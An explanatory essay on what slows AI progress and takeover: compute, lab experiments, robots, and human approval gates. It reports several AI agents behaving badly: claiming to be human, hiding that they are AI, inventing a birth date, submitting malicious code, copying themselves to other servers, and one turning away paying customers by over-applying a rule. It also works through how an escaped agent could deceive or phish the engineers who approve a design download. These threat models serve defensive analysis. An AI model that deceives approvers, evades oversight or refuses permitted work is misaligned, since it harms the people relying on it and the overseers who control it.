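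Computing is only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes computing used to run experiments, run AI researchers and train the next model, and adds human labour and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling from human labour alone. If AI can do a share *α* of research tasks and humans must do the rest, unlimited computing can multiply research capacity by at most 1/(1 − *α*)^(1/(1−*σ*)), where *σ* is now the elasticity between tasks and is below 1. This ceiling rises steeply as the last few tasks are automated. With 90% of tasks automated, it is 100 times the human-only level if *σ* is 0.5, but only about 10 times if *σ* is near zero.

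### What researchers and laboratories report

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere. Computing came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews, and data in 5. Some who mentioned computing saw it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve. In 10 interviews, researchers gave scarce computing as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One thought $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. The researchers disagreed about whether computing would stop a rapid acceleration. These are opinions from August and September 2025, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

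Anthropic said in June 2026 that its models had sped up its coding, debugging and research, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

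Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement in an interview published on 29 November, calling it a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements are compatible because AI can do much of the work behind each gain while the rate of progress stays the same. This could happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if finished code has to wait for computing power. The October report is still the better evidence on speed because it compares progress over time, but it describes only one company. The 88% figure also counts changes with any human involvement, which could mean an hour of work or a single sentence of instruction.

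This evidence suggests that the need for computing power and the remaining human work have so far offset much of the time AI saves in writing code. These constraints make a jump to far greater ability within days less likely, but they don't rule out fast progress over a few years, because companies keep buying hardware and automating more tasks.

### How few places have enough computing

The hardware for this research is concentrated in a small number of very large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. The site cost $6.4 billion, and its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts. It is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more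 than a million H100s.

Even a rich company with government support can't close such a gap quickly. Huawei's main constraint is the fast memory that accelerators need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Anyone building a data center also needs a power supply and often the consent of local voters, who have lately tended to refuse it.

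An agent that escaped onto rented servers or television boxes would have only a tiny fraction of its former owner's computing power for research. It might still find useful ideas, since some need little testing. But to train a frontier model with those ideas, it would need to use thousands of accelerators for weeks in a data center whose owner pays for every one of them.

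## Why experiments and machines set the pace

If an agent steals the design of the unreleased product, somebody still has to order parts, build a prototype, find out why it overheats and build another. Many of the largest effects that people hope for or fear from advanced AI, such as new medicines or factories run by robots, also require physical work. Faster thinking shortens these projects only to the extent that thinking was slowing them down.

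### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to a research project. If a fraction *p* of the project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

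*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes 90% of a project's time, thinking ten times faster makes the project about 5.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking makes it only 10 times faster, because the other tenth of the work still takes as long as before. If thinking takes 30% of the time, the project can become at most about 1.4 times faster.

It can be hard to tell why laboratory work is slow. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 interpreted two sets of raw measurements of a chemical compound, one in 23 minutes and the other in 19. The contract laboratory's report on the same sample had arrived four days after the first measurement. The laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two kinds of measurement, and Anthropic attributes the delay to the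 laboratory analysing molecules one at a time while other work came up. A more intelligent chemist with the same queue would have been hardly any faster. Most of the time Claude saved came from starting at once, so AI can shorten the wait for human attention as well as the thinking.

Amdahl's law applies only if the steps of a project stay the same. When AI makes thinking faster, people can change the steps, for example by analysing a problem more thoroughly so that they need fewer experiments. The law sets a limit on how much AI can speed up today's projects, but a project redesigned around AI may exceed that limit.

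### Choosing the right experiment

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, models how far better choices can reduce the number of experiments. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A fraction *r* of them would lead to progress. Luuk represents intelligence by *β*, the probability that the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. The rest of the time the researcher picks at random, and then has a chance *r* of picking a productive hypothesis anyway. The probability that a given test is productive is therefore

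π(*β*) = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

The next success takes 1/π(*β*) tests on average, so a researcher with a low *β* needs π(*β*_high)/π(*β*_low) times as many tests as one with a high *β*.

An agent with a *β* of 0.9 is only 1.7 times faster than a researcher with a *β* of 0.1 if half of all hypotheses are productive, because the researcher often succeeds by luck. If one in ten is productive, their chances of success are 0.91 and 0.19, and the agent is about 4.8 times faster. As *r*, the share of productive hypotheses, approaches zero, luck stops helping either of them and the agent's speed advantage approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9 times, which is the upper limit however difficult the subject is.

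Luuk then simulated such searches. Each simulated world had 100 possible discoveries, some of which became testable only after others. The agent began with a tenth of them, and there were nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A test took one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. The table gives the average time to finish when no step needed authorisation.

| Probability of picking the best hypothesis | Digital tests | Physical tests |
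|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

Even an agent that chooses perfectly needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Both figures represent roughly nine tests run one after another. The physical version also had more complicated interactions between discoveries, so test time may not explain the whole gap. Improving from a *β* of 0.9 to perfect choices hardly helps, because an agent that already chooses well wastes few tests.

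Luuk emphasises the floor of about nine tests, but the number of tests also falls a lot before reaching it. If each physical test takes a week, the researcher with a *β* of 0.1 needs about 20 months, and the agent with a *β* of 0.9 needs less than ten weeks. Ten weeks is too slow for a takeover within days, but fast enough to win most commercial or military races against someone who needs 20 months.

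The simulations also show when intelligence matters little. When agents began with 70% of the discoveries and there were no useless hypotheses, raising *β* from 0.1 to 0.9 made them only 1.8 times faster. With three useless hypotheses for every real one, the gain rose to 7.5 times. Luuk's "fast-takeoff dilemma" is that superior intelligence gives a big advantage only in a large and confusing search, which in the physical world takes many slow tests. The dilemma doesn't apply to software, where a search can be large and confusing while each test takes seconds.

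### How firm the floor is

The speed-up has a ceiling because Luuk represents intelligence as a probability, *β*. A probability can't exceed 1, so no agent can be more than ten times better than a researcher whose *β* is 0.1. But no one has measured the *β* of a human chemist. Luuk also simulated agents with a *β* of 0.009, and the agent at 0.9 outperformed them by a factor of 55 in the physical setting. The model shows that the advantage has a limit once both values are fixed, but it can't be used to determine those values.

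The model also holds the time per test fixed, which Luuk calls the model's strongest structural commitment in the appendix. But an intelligent agent might use its first experiments to develop better instruments. Suppose a project needs nine tests of 100 time units each, and after three extra tests the agent has a method that is ten times faster. The project then takes 390 units instead of 900. A project of 90 tests would take 1,200 instead of 9,000. Something like this happened in genetics, where reading the first human genome took 13 years and a machine now reads one in about a day. Luuk correctly replies that each new method must also be tested at the old speed, but a researcher does this testing only once and benefits in every later experiment.

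A prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, while measuring one in a laboratory can take months. It can do this because it was trained on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century. Where such data doesn't exist, researchers have to run the experiments first. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in 1964. Physicists confirmed it only in 2012, after building a 27-kilometre ring of magnets to look for it. With better reasoning, they might have built the machine sooner, but they would still have needed it to confirm the particle.

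Running experiments side by side weakens the floor further. Luuk argues that this produces more results without shortening any single test, or any chain in which each test depends on the last. The longest chain then sets the pace, and the total number of tests stops mattering. If the nine necessary discoveries form three layers, and a laboratory can test every available hypothesis at once, the search takes 300 units, and a researcher who chooses at random finishes as quickly as a genius. The scarce input is then laboratory equipment, which depends on money and access.

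Finally, each of Luuk's tests accepts or rejects one hypothesis, while a well-designed experiment can provide evidence about many. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and each test takes a day. Testing the samples one by one takes about 500 days on average. A researcher who mixes half of them together, tests the mixture and keeps halving whichever group contains the contamination needs only ten. Luuk expects more informative experiments to help only by a constant factor, because the perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. But that chooser always guesses right, which Luuk admits is unrealistic. A real researcher can't know in advance which sample is contaminated, and a better experiment is the best substitute for knowing. The advantage also grows with the number of samples, rather than staying constant.

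Luuk's argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the simulations first suggest. A physical project has some minimum duration that intelligence can't remove. That minimum depends on how many steps must happen one after another and how long the slowest of them takes, so nobody can calculate it from the number of facts to discover. For example, the standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats lasts two years because the researchers are waiting for the rats to grow old.

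### Beginners at the bench

Carrying out an experiment also takes skill. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If knowledge were the main thing beginners lacked, a beginner advised by such a model should have done well in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.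 They received objectives and safety training but no instructions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

Almost no one completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

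Measured by partial progress, people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, the core task with the most successes, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped somewhat, and a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

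The participants' opinions support this finding. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video of someone's hands may teach a manual skill better than a written explanation. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Some of the trouble was intellectual, though. Participants who used the models ordered supplies sooner than the other group, but they got the order right no more often because the models often recommended the wrong materials or wrote incorrect DNA sequences. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. If the trial were repeated, current models would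 probably make fewer of these errors, but participants would still have to learn to keep cells alive.

The same review reports a 2026 study of purely digital biology tasks, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. That figure and the 1.4 from Hong and colleagues measure different things, so their ratio means little. But the larger figure for digital tasks fits Amdahl's law, which implies that AI helps most with tasks made up entirely of thinking.

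However, the UK AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the details, and the link may arise because keener participants both ask more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link of this kind in the cell task. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, which is too few to settle the matter.

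The trial tested beginners, who lacked the manual skills of a trained scientist, so it may underestimate what AI does for a professional laboratory. A dangerous project also needs more than success at the bench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

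### When AI designs and a laboratory tests

Professional laboratories can divide the work so that AI does the thinking and skilled staff or machines do the rest. In the larger of two experiments Anthropic reported in August 2026, Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to particular target proteins, as many medicines do. A specialist has traditionally needed weeks or months to do the design work for each target. Claude worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, and people did little beyond approving access and keeping the computers running.

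Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 of the designs. Of these, 354 attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. In the best set-up, 35% of designs worked, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical campaign. A single-target session could use up to 2,500 hours of H100 time, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at the rental prices given by Air and colleagues.

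Suppose design takes six weeks and laboratory testing takes four. If AI cuts design to two days, the whole cycle shortens from 70 days to 30, which is 2.3 times as fast. Even instant design would make it only 2.5 times as fast, because the tests would still take four weeks. Going faster than that requires speeding up the laboratory work.

The better success rate doesn't save much time either, because the laboratory tests many designs at once. To expect ten working proteins, researchers would have to order about 80 designs at a typical campaign's success rate, or about 28 at Claude's best rate. Ordering fewer designs saves a good deal of money but almost no time. More accurate design would shorten the project only if it spared the researchers a second round.

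The results also show why the designs have to be tested in the laboratory. Claude had already screened them with software that predicts how proteins fit together, yet almost three-quarters failed. None of the 90 designs for one target attached to it. Opus 4.8 succeeded on another target where Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. A sixteenth target gave no usable results because the protein clumped in the laboratory.

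Some projects let a model see the results of one round of experiments and plan the next. OpenAI points out that mathematicians can check an idea without an experiment, but most advances in biology depend on trying something, measuring it and trying again. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio therefore had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds, and the model introduced a new mechanism.

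In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. In six rounds the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and cut the cost of the ingredients from $698 to $422 a gram. Each round averaged about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person with a pipette could manage, but the model could learn from a round only after it finished. Automation makes experiments cheaper and more numerous, and lets them run through the night, but it doesn't shorten a reaction that takes eight hours.

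### A discovery in 21 hours

AI can avoid the laboratory for a while by searching data that laboratories have already produced. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) describes such a search. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours on more than 200,000 sequences from one family of enzymes, using about 210 million tokens. That adds up to about 20,000 hours of work, or roughly ten years for a full-time researcher.

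One AI agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an unusual enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before concluding that the system was new. Scientists in Anthropic's laboratory then showed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA.

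The search did not reveal what the system is for. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reported this on the day of the announcement, and the function was still unknown two weeks later. Two weeks is a very short time in biology. Researchers first noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and twenty years passed before an experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses. Most of that time went to the steps after the first observation, and some of it passed because few people were interested. AI could eliminate the delay caused by lack of interest much more easily than the time those steps take.

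The speed of the search is also in dispute. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, who called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that Claude did not train on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. If people did point the agents towards the right family of enzymes, some of the thinking happened before the 21 hours began.

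### Returns to intelligence

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks how much extra intelligence is worth when other factors limit progress, including the speed of the physical world, missing data and human institutions. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Amodei expects these factors to restrict AI heavily at first, but he expects AI to overcome many of them over time, for instance by inventing better experimental methods. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

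Amdahl's law shows what that prediction requires. AI can make a field ten times faster only if the delays it can't shorten take up no more than a tenth of the time the work takes now. Developing a new drug commonly takes more than ten years, and about half of that is spent on trials in people. If the trials stayed as they are, perfect thinking and instant laboratory work would make the whole process only about twice as fast.

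Amodei answers that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and statistics supports this. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients, and researchers can recruit them sooner. A better drug also fails less often. But if a side effect appears after five years, a trial has to last five years to find it. Anthropic itself says that much of the work of speeding up drug development is more about policy and operations than science.

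Amodei and Luuk disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Luuk counts anything that takes months or years as slow, so Amodei's decade of rapid progress would also count as slow. Neither expects a new medicine, or a new weapon that needs real research, to go from idea to working product within days. They disagree about how quickly AI could shorten the delays. Genome sequencing shows that delays can shrink enormously, but that took decades of engineering.

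### Robots and unfamiliar work

An AI system that could operate its own machines would not need people to do physical work for it. Factory robots have repeated fixed movements for decades, but in laboratories and workshops, robots often face situations that nobody programmed them to handle. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. Mistakes in tidying usually do little harm, but many procedures require every step to be right. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step procedure only about 36% of the time. Automated laboratories and factories avoid much of this problem by keeping every object where the machine expects it, so they work well but each handles only a limited range of tasks.

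The number of robots also limits what AI could do with them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that production has been doubling about every three years on average across different types. Manufacturers could build more robots from existing supplies of most parts. The main exception is a type of precision gear, whose supply limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. At the current growth rate, production would take almost 15 years to reach that limit. Demand from capable AI could make this much faster, but companies would have to build new factories before output could rise far above the trend.

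### How fast factories could multiply

Some researchers expect the physical economy to accelerate sharply once AI can do all the thinking. *The industrial explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, whose number could double about once a year with today's physical technology. In the last stage, machines assemble things on a very small scale, close to the limits of physics.

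The first stage needs no new robots, so it could begin soonest. It would also let a well-funded agent get physical work done by hiring people and telling them what to do. The tenfold figure seems high for better instructions alone. If workers spend 30% of their shift deciding what to do or correcting mistakes, perfect instructions would make them about 1.4 times as productive. The rest would have to come from better machines and products, more workers or longer operating hours, most of which take time to arrange.

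The estimate for the second stage depends on how much equipment a factory can produce compared with how much it contains. As an invented example, suppose each dollar's worth of equipment makes 80 cents' worth of new equipment a year, while 10% of the old equipment wears out. If new machines start work immediately, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. If installing them takes a year, doubling takes about 1.6 years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on US industry and also finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

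Over ten years, a yearly doubling would multiply the number of robots by about 1,000, while the present trend, a doubling every three years, would multiply it by about ten. Even a yearly doubling is slow compared with how fast software can spread. In tests by Air and colleagues, copies of AI models spread to another server within hours. A government that noticed a rapidly growing robot industry would have months or years to respond before the industry became overwhelming.

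*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses a case for production doubling in as little as a week, and the limits that natural resources would impose. Twenty weekly doublings would multiply production about a million times, so growth at that rate would soon run out of energy or raw materials. It would also require manufacturing technology that doesn't exist yet, which people or machines would have to develop through the kind of experiments Luuk describes.

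The yearly doubling figure assumes that machines do all the work, including mining, repairs and construction. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and all of today's workers moved to those tasks, output could grow about tenfold before a shortage of workers limited it. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in a little over three years.

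## Where people and institutions must agree

A robot factory that doubles every year needs building permits, suppliers who extend credit and a bank that will open an account. An AI agent trying to obtain an unreleased design needs a second engineer to approve every download. Such agreement can be a strong barrier because greater intelligence doesn't give an AI the authority to grant it itself. But people can be deceived, and their dislike of waiting can lead them to rush or skip checks.

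### How an authorisation gate works

At the company's authorisation gate, the server sends the details of each request for the file to a second engineer, who approves or refuses it on another device. The server releases the file only after checking that approval. The approval must specify this file and this request, because a general permission to "continue" could cover almost anything.

Designers can strengthen the gate with identity checks, which make it harder for an agent to pose as the second engineer. They can also require a physical key, usually a small device that signs a request only when a person touches it. A waiting period gives other people time to notice the request and cancel it. Luuk recommends such measures for critical digital systems and calls this putting "physics in the loop".

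Deceiving one person should not be enough to get past a security barrier. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of deceiving any given engineer. If one named engineer must approve a file download, the agent gets the file 10% of the time. If two named engineers must both approve and each checks independently, it succeeds 1% of the time. But if the second engineer approves half of the requests without checking because a colleague has already signed, it succeeds 5.5% of the time.

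The rule about who may approve matters just as much. If any two of the six engineers can approve, and the agent can approach all six, it finds two it can deceive about 11% of the time, which is slightly worse than relying on one named engineer. This calculation assumes that nobody who sees through the deception raises the alarm, so a company that makes reporting quick and easy is much better protected.

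### What waiting costs a fast agent

Luuk reran the simulated searches with gates, which required authorisation for ten of the 100 possible discoveries. Many other discoveries depended on these ten. A gated test took 20 units of time instead of one in the digital setting, and 500 instead of 100 in the physical one. The table compares an agent that picks the best hypothesis 10% of the time with one that picks it 90% of the time.

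| Setting | Time at 10% | Time at 90% | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, the gates add about 41 units to the better agent's time and about 56 to the other's. Because the better agent has so little other work, its search becomes 4.9 times as long, while the other agent's becomes only 1.6 times as long. The better agent also puts off the slow steps, so once it has finished all the quick ones, it can only wait.

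Longer waits would shrink the advantage further. Suppose a unit is one minute and each agent has to wait twice for an engineer to come back in the morning, 15 hours each time. The searches then take about 1,890 and 1,810 minutes, so the better agent is only 4% faster.

Luuk concludes that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. That is true of the ratio, but the better agent's lead grows from about 80 to about 95 units of time. Gates that hold up both sides would not help someone racing against the agent, but they would give the company's security staff nearly five times as long to notice the agent before it finished.

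In the model, no agent can bypass a gate, forge an approval or talk an approver into agreeing, which makes gates look stronger than they are. But every request is also approved after the delay, which makes them look weaker. A real approver can refuse, as the maintainer of the public software project did when an agent in AISI's July test submitted malicious code. The figure of 2.8 is therefore not a forecast for any real system. The reasoning behind it, that a fast agent spends most of its time waiting for slower steps, is still sound.

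### Changing minds and getting permission

An agent that can't bypass a gate can try to persuade the person who operates it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and talking to a model moved their ratings 41 to 52% further than reading a message it had written. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to the person added little to the effect. The set-up most optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points. More persuasive systems also tended to make more false claims.

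A 16-point shift is large for one conversation about politics, but it is much less useful for getting past a security barrier. An engineer whose willingness to release the file rises from 5 to 21 out of 100 will still refuse. The engineer may also lose a job for releasing it wrongly, whereas participants risked nothing by changing their minds. Persuasion of this kind is probably a bigger danger to close votes than to well-run security systems, because small shifts in many people's opinions can change the result of an election that one side would otherwise lose by two points.

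Experiments on deception come closer to what a thief would do. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent targeted emails to 101 volunteers. When an AI system researched and wrote the messages without human help, 54% of recipients clicked on a link, the same rate as for messages by human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary spam. At 54%, an agent that wrote to all six engineers would almost certainly get at least one click, but the chance that two particular engineers would both click is 29%.

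A click may lead to a stolen login even though it isn't an approval, and a 29% click rate is far too high for a company to rely on two people reading email. The second approval needs to depend on something a message can't supply, such as the touch of a physical key or a call that the approver places to a known number. Neither experiment tested whether AI can persuade a trained approver to break a written rule, and both used models much weaker than today's, but they show that an approval process should not depend on approvers never being fooled.

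### An AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

Most agreements that an AI agent needs are ordinary. Customers have to buy, suppliers have to deliver, and somebody has to be allowed to sign the contract. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In its first months in 2025, Claudius lost money, at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

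Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits the procedures with much of the improvement. It still gave Claudius no means of payment, so Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase.

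Another approval requirement worked badly. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Cash refused over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up an item's full price instead of part of it. Claudius and Cash ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same weaknesses, and a second approver that makes the same mistakes as the first adds little protection.

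Both agents also agreed to a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, but learned that it had no authority to hire anyone. One employee then convinced it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the AI manager. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Cash. An agent in charge of approvals can thus be persuaded too, and a thief might deceive it more easily than they could deceive an engineer.

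### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The models behind Claudius are now more than a year old. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs asked three current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to invent and run five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a web browser and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages to customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

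Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 businesses run by AI agents had lost money after 77 hours. Losses ranged from $18 to $503, and the businesses made 12 sales between them. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, puts their total revenue at $825.91 and their total loss at $2,742, before the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of the sales, mostly permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent so little on advertising. It applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

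The business ran for only three days, and many human founders would also have lost money in that time. Andon Labs had no human competitors in the trial. The closest comparison is with a typical business run by people, where about 4% of those who click on an advertisement buy something, against 1.7% for Fable. Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. The customers and suppliers are also simulated, so the agent never has to convince a real stranger that its new website is trustworthy.

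Agents in the trial also faced ordinary identity checks. GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів* reports that Microsoft's advertising service blocked Fable's account because it had no verification documents. Other forms asked only for a date of birth. Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to give a false date. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Forms that accept any answer without checking it stop only honest agents. The document requirement stopped Fable regardless of its honesty, though an agent with forged documents might have got through.

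### People who work for an AI

Agents can also hire people for work they can't do themselves. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed the staff. It found decorators on a review site, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. It explained to one that it had no face after the applicant remarked that its camera seemed to be off.

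Getting people to work for an AI was therefore easy, at least for ordinary jobs at ordinary pay, but making the work profitable was harder. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs had paid for the AI, and had just over $60,000 of its budget left. Sales averaged about $130 a day, but Luna had estimated that the shop needed $500 a day to break even. One book that normally costs $25 was priced at $48. A clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the job as almost running the store alone, with an AI that "has a checklist".

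Luna's authority also had limits that the shop's customers couldn't see. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and has stepped in several times over labour law. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to look the policy up and reconsider the worker's position. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

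A hired worker can do physical tasks, speak and perhaps use a bank account on an AI agent's behalf, but can't give the agent more authority than the worker has. An agent trying to steal a design would therefore do better to bribe one engineer who can approve the download than to hire a hundred strangers who can't. Strangers might still help unknowingly if the agent splits the theft into errands that each look harmless. But workers notice odd requests and can refuse them. They also remember who paid them, and each extra accomplice is another person who might talk.

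### How fast institutions change

The same need for agreement could slow AI across a whole economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that distinguishes capability from power, also separates inventing a method from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole building around many small motors, which took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators, insurers and courts want evidence first. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and much human work to shift towards supervising it.

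Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people in law, medicine and government started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Unlike electric motors, which needed new buildings, a chatbot needs only a browser. A sufficiently capable AI could also do some of the reorganising itself. The slow-adoption argument is also weak because it concerns the average organisation. If one AI company hands its own research over to agents, slow adoption by hospitals and town councils won't delay that.

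Spending records from 2026 support part of each view. Ramp, a firm that handles corporate payments, found that the share of its business customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October, which Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes as nearly a tripling. That is faster than factories adopted electricity. But Ramp's economists also looked at when businesses use AI. Agents working on their own around the clock would produce a good deal of weekend use, yet Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions.

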